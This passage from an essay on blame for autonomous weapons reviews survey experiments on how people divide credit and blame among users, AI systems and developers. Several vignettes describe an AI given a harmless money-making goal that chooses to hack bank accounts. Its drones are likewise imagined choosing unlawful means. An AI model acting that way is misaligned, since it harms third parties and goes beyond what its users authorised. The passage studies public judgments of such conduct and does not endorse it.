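Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the asymmetry with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. The post is either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it unaided, with a standard language model, or with one trained further on Robin's own writing. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used the standard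 model instead of writing unaided. A programming error spoiled the unaided group in Singapore.

| Country | Change in credit for a helpful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Robin got less credit in all three countries when using the machine, but not significantly less blame in any of them. In Britain and the United States, Robin regained most of the lost credit when the model was trained on Robin's own writing, which fits the idea that credit depends on earlier effort. In China, Robin regained less than half, and the difference from the standard model was not significant. An officer who had spent months training a weapon on her own tactics might similarly get more praise for its successes.

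Earp and colleagues warn against comparing credit scores directly with blame scores, because participants gave them on different scales. The analogy with the radar case is also loose, because Robin had the post on the screen and could have read it properly, but the commander never saw the drones' plan.

### When the machine chooses the unlawful means

The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) match the radar case more closely. A user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. As in the radar case, the human sets a harmless goal and the machine chooses criminal means that achieve it.

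In the first experiment, 50 people from Britain and the United States rated the user and the system separately, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the system 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated how far each could have foreseen the outcome, giving the system an average of 68 and the user 38. Participants disagreed a lot, with a standard deviation of 35 points for the user's blame score.

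Later experiments changed who decided what, with between about 50 and 85 participants for each version.

| Version | Blame for whoever gave the instruction | Blame for whoever did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 (user) | 47 (AI) |
| User tells the AI to make money, AI chooses hacking | 50 (user) | 74 (AI) |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 (user) | 73 (AI) |
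| AI tells a person to make money, person chooses hacking | 26 (AI) | 94 (person) |

In the third version the user gave no instruction to make money, yet got almost the same blame as in the second. In both versions the machine chose the crime, and participants gave the user about half of the maximum blame, well below the 87 for a user who asked for the crime. If these ratings carried over to the attack on the crew, the public would mostly blame the drones and would blame the commander less.

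The commander might well be blamed more than the user in the experiment, however. Bertram Malle and other psychologists have proposed that blame for unintended harm depends on a person's obligation and capacity to prevent it, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses their account in a study of mock jurors. The user was an ordinary person with a money-making request, while the commander had a legal duty to take precautions and could have kept the drones on the ground.

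Carro and Lagnado then added the system's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, and the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer about as highly as the system for causing the losses and being able to foresee them. Ratings of the user were lower than in the earlier experiment, while ratings of the system hardly changed. This suggests that if an inquiry published evidence against the drones' designers, people would see the commander as less responsible, even though her actions would be the same.

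In the other version, the developer had run the tests, learned that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants did not blame this developer significantly more than the one who had not run the tests. This doesn't clearly show that people treat wilful ignorance as no better than knowledge, because in this version the user had also asked for the hacking outright. If people do treat them alike, that would matter for an armed force that skimps on a weapons review.

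### Foresight, success and lethal strikes

Carro and Lagnado measured foreseeability but did not vary it by itself, and the hacking succeeded in every version. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) comes closer to separating foreseeability from outcome. Its participants judged a human, a company or a robot that made the same decision, and the story varied whether the decision-maker knew about a possible harm and whether the harm happened. Participants blamed the human and the company about equally, and generally blamed the robot somewhat less. When the decision-maker had not known about the possible harm, participants blamed the human or the company more if the harm happened, but blamed the robot less.

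The commander is in the same position as the human who did not know. Going by that result, people would blame her more if a crew came to the substation that week than if none did, though her launch would be the same. Many people evidently let luck affect blame, whether or not they should.

Malle and two colleagues surveyed people about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to decide whether to launch a strike that might kill a child. Most participants who were willing to judge a machine thought it should make the same decision as the pilot, but they blamed pilot and machine differently for the same choice. The researchers suspected that people more readily see a pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify his decision. Because participants judged whoever made the decision, the result is more informative about the drones than about the officer who launched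 them.

Elsewhere the findings conflict. Carro and Lagnado list studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, and one in healthcare in which they judged the two similarly. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed a machine's developer more when a patient died, but the machine's ability to explain itself accounted for only about 1% of the variation in judgments. Making a weapon explainable may therefore do little to change how the public divides the blame.

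Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who read a few paragraphs about strangers. Soldiers might judge the commander differently, because they know how little an officer can check in a week or because they hold officers to a higher standard. An experiment on the radar case would vary whether a reviewer had warned the commander and whether the radars went silent, and would ask both soldiers and civilians to rate the commander, the designers and the weapon.

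### What surveys can settle

Surveys are a good way to predict whether people will accept a system of accountability. If the public blames the drones, a government may find it easy to avoid holding any person responsible, and the victims' families may get no explanation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* points out that moral blame and financial responsibility don't always go together, so the public may still want the state to pay. An armed force could also use surveys to learn whether its own officers expect to be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. If they don't, they will probably take less care before launching one.

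Surveys can't show who is responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, draw on a distinction between being responsible and being held responsible. In their two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each, participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same task, but gave the humans more responsibility for carrying it out and overseeing it. Most philosophers think that machines are not proper objects of blame, and a high blame rating from the public doesn't refute them.

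Carro and Lagnado's last experiment shows that the ratings can change a lot for no good reason. They told the bank story again but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, even though the user made the same request and knew no more about the system.
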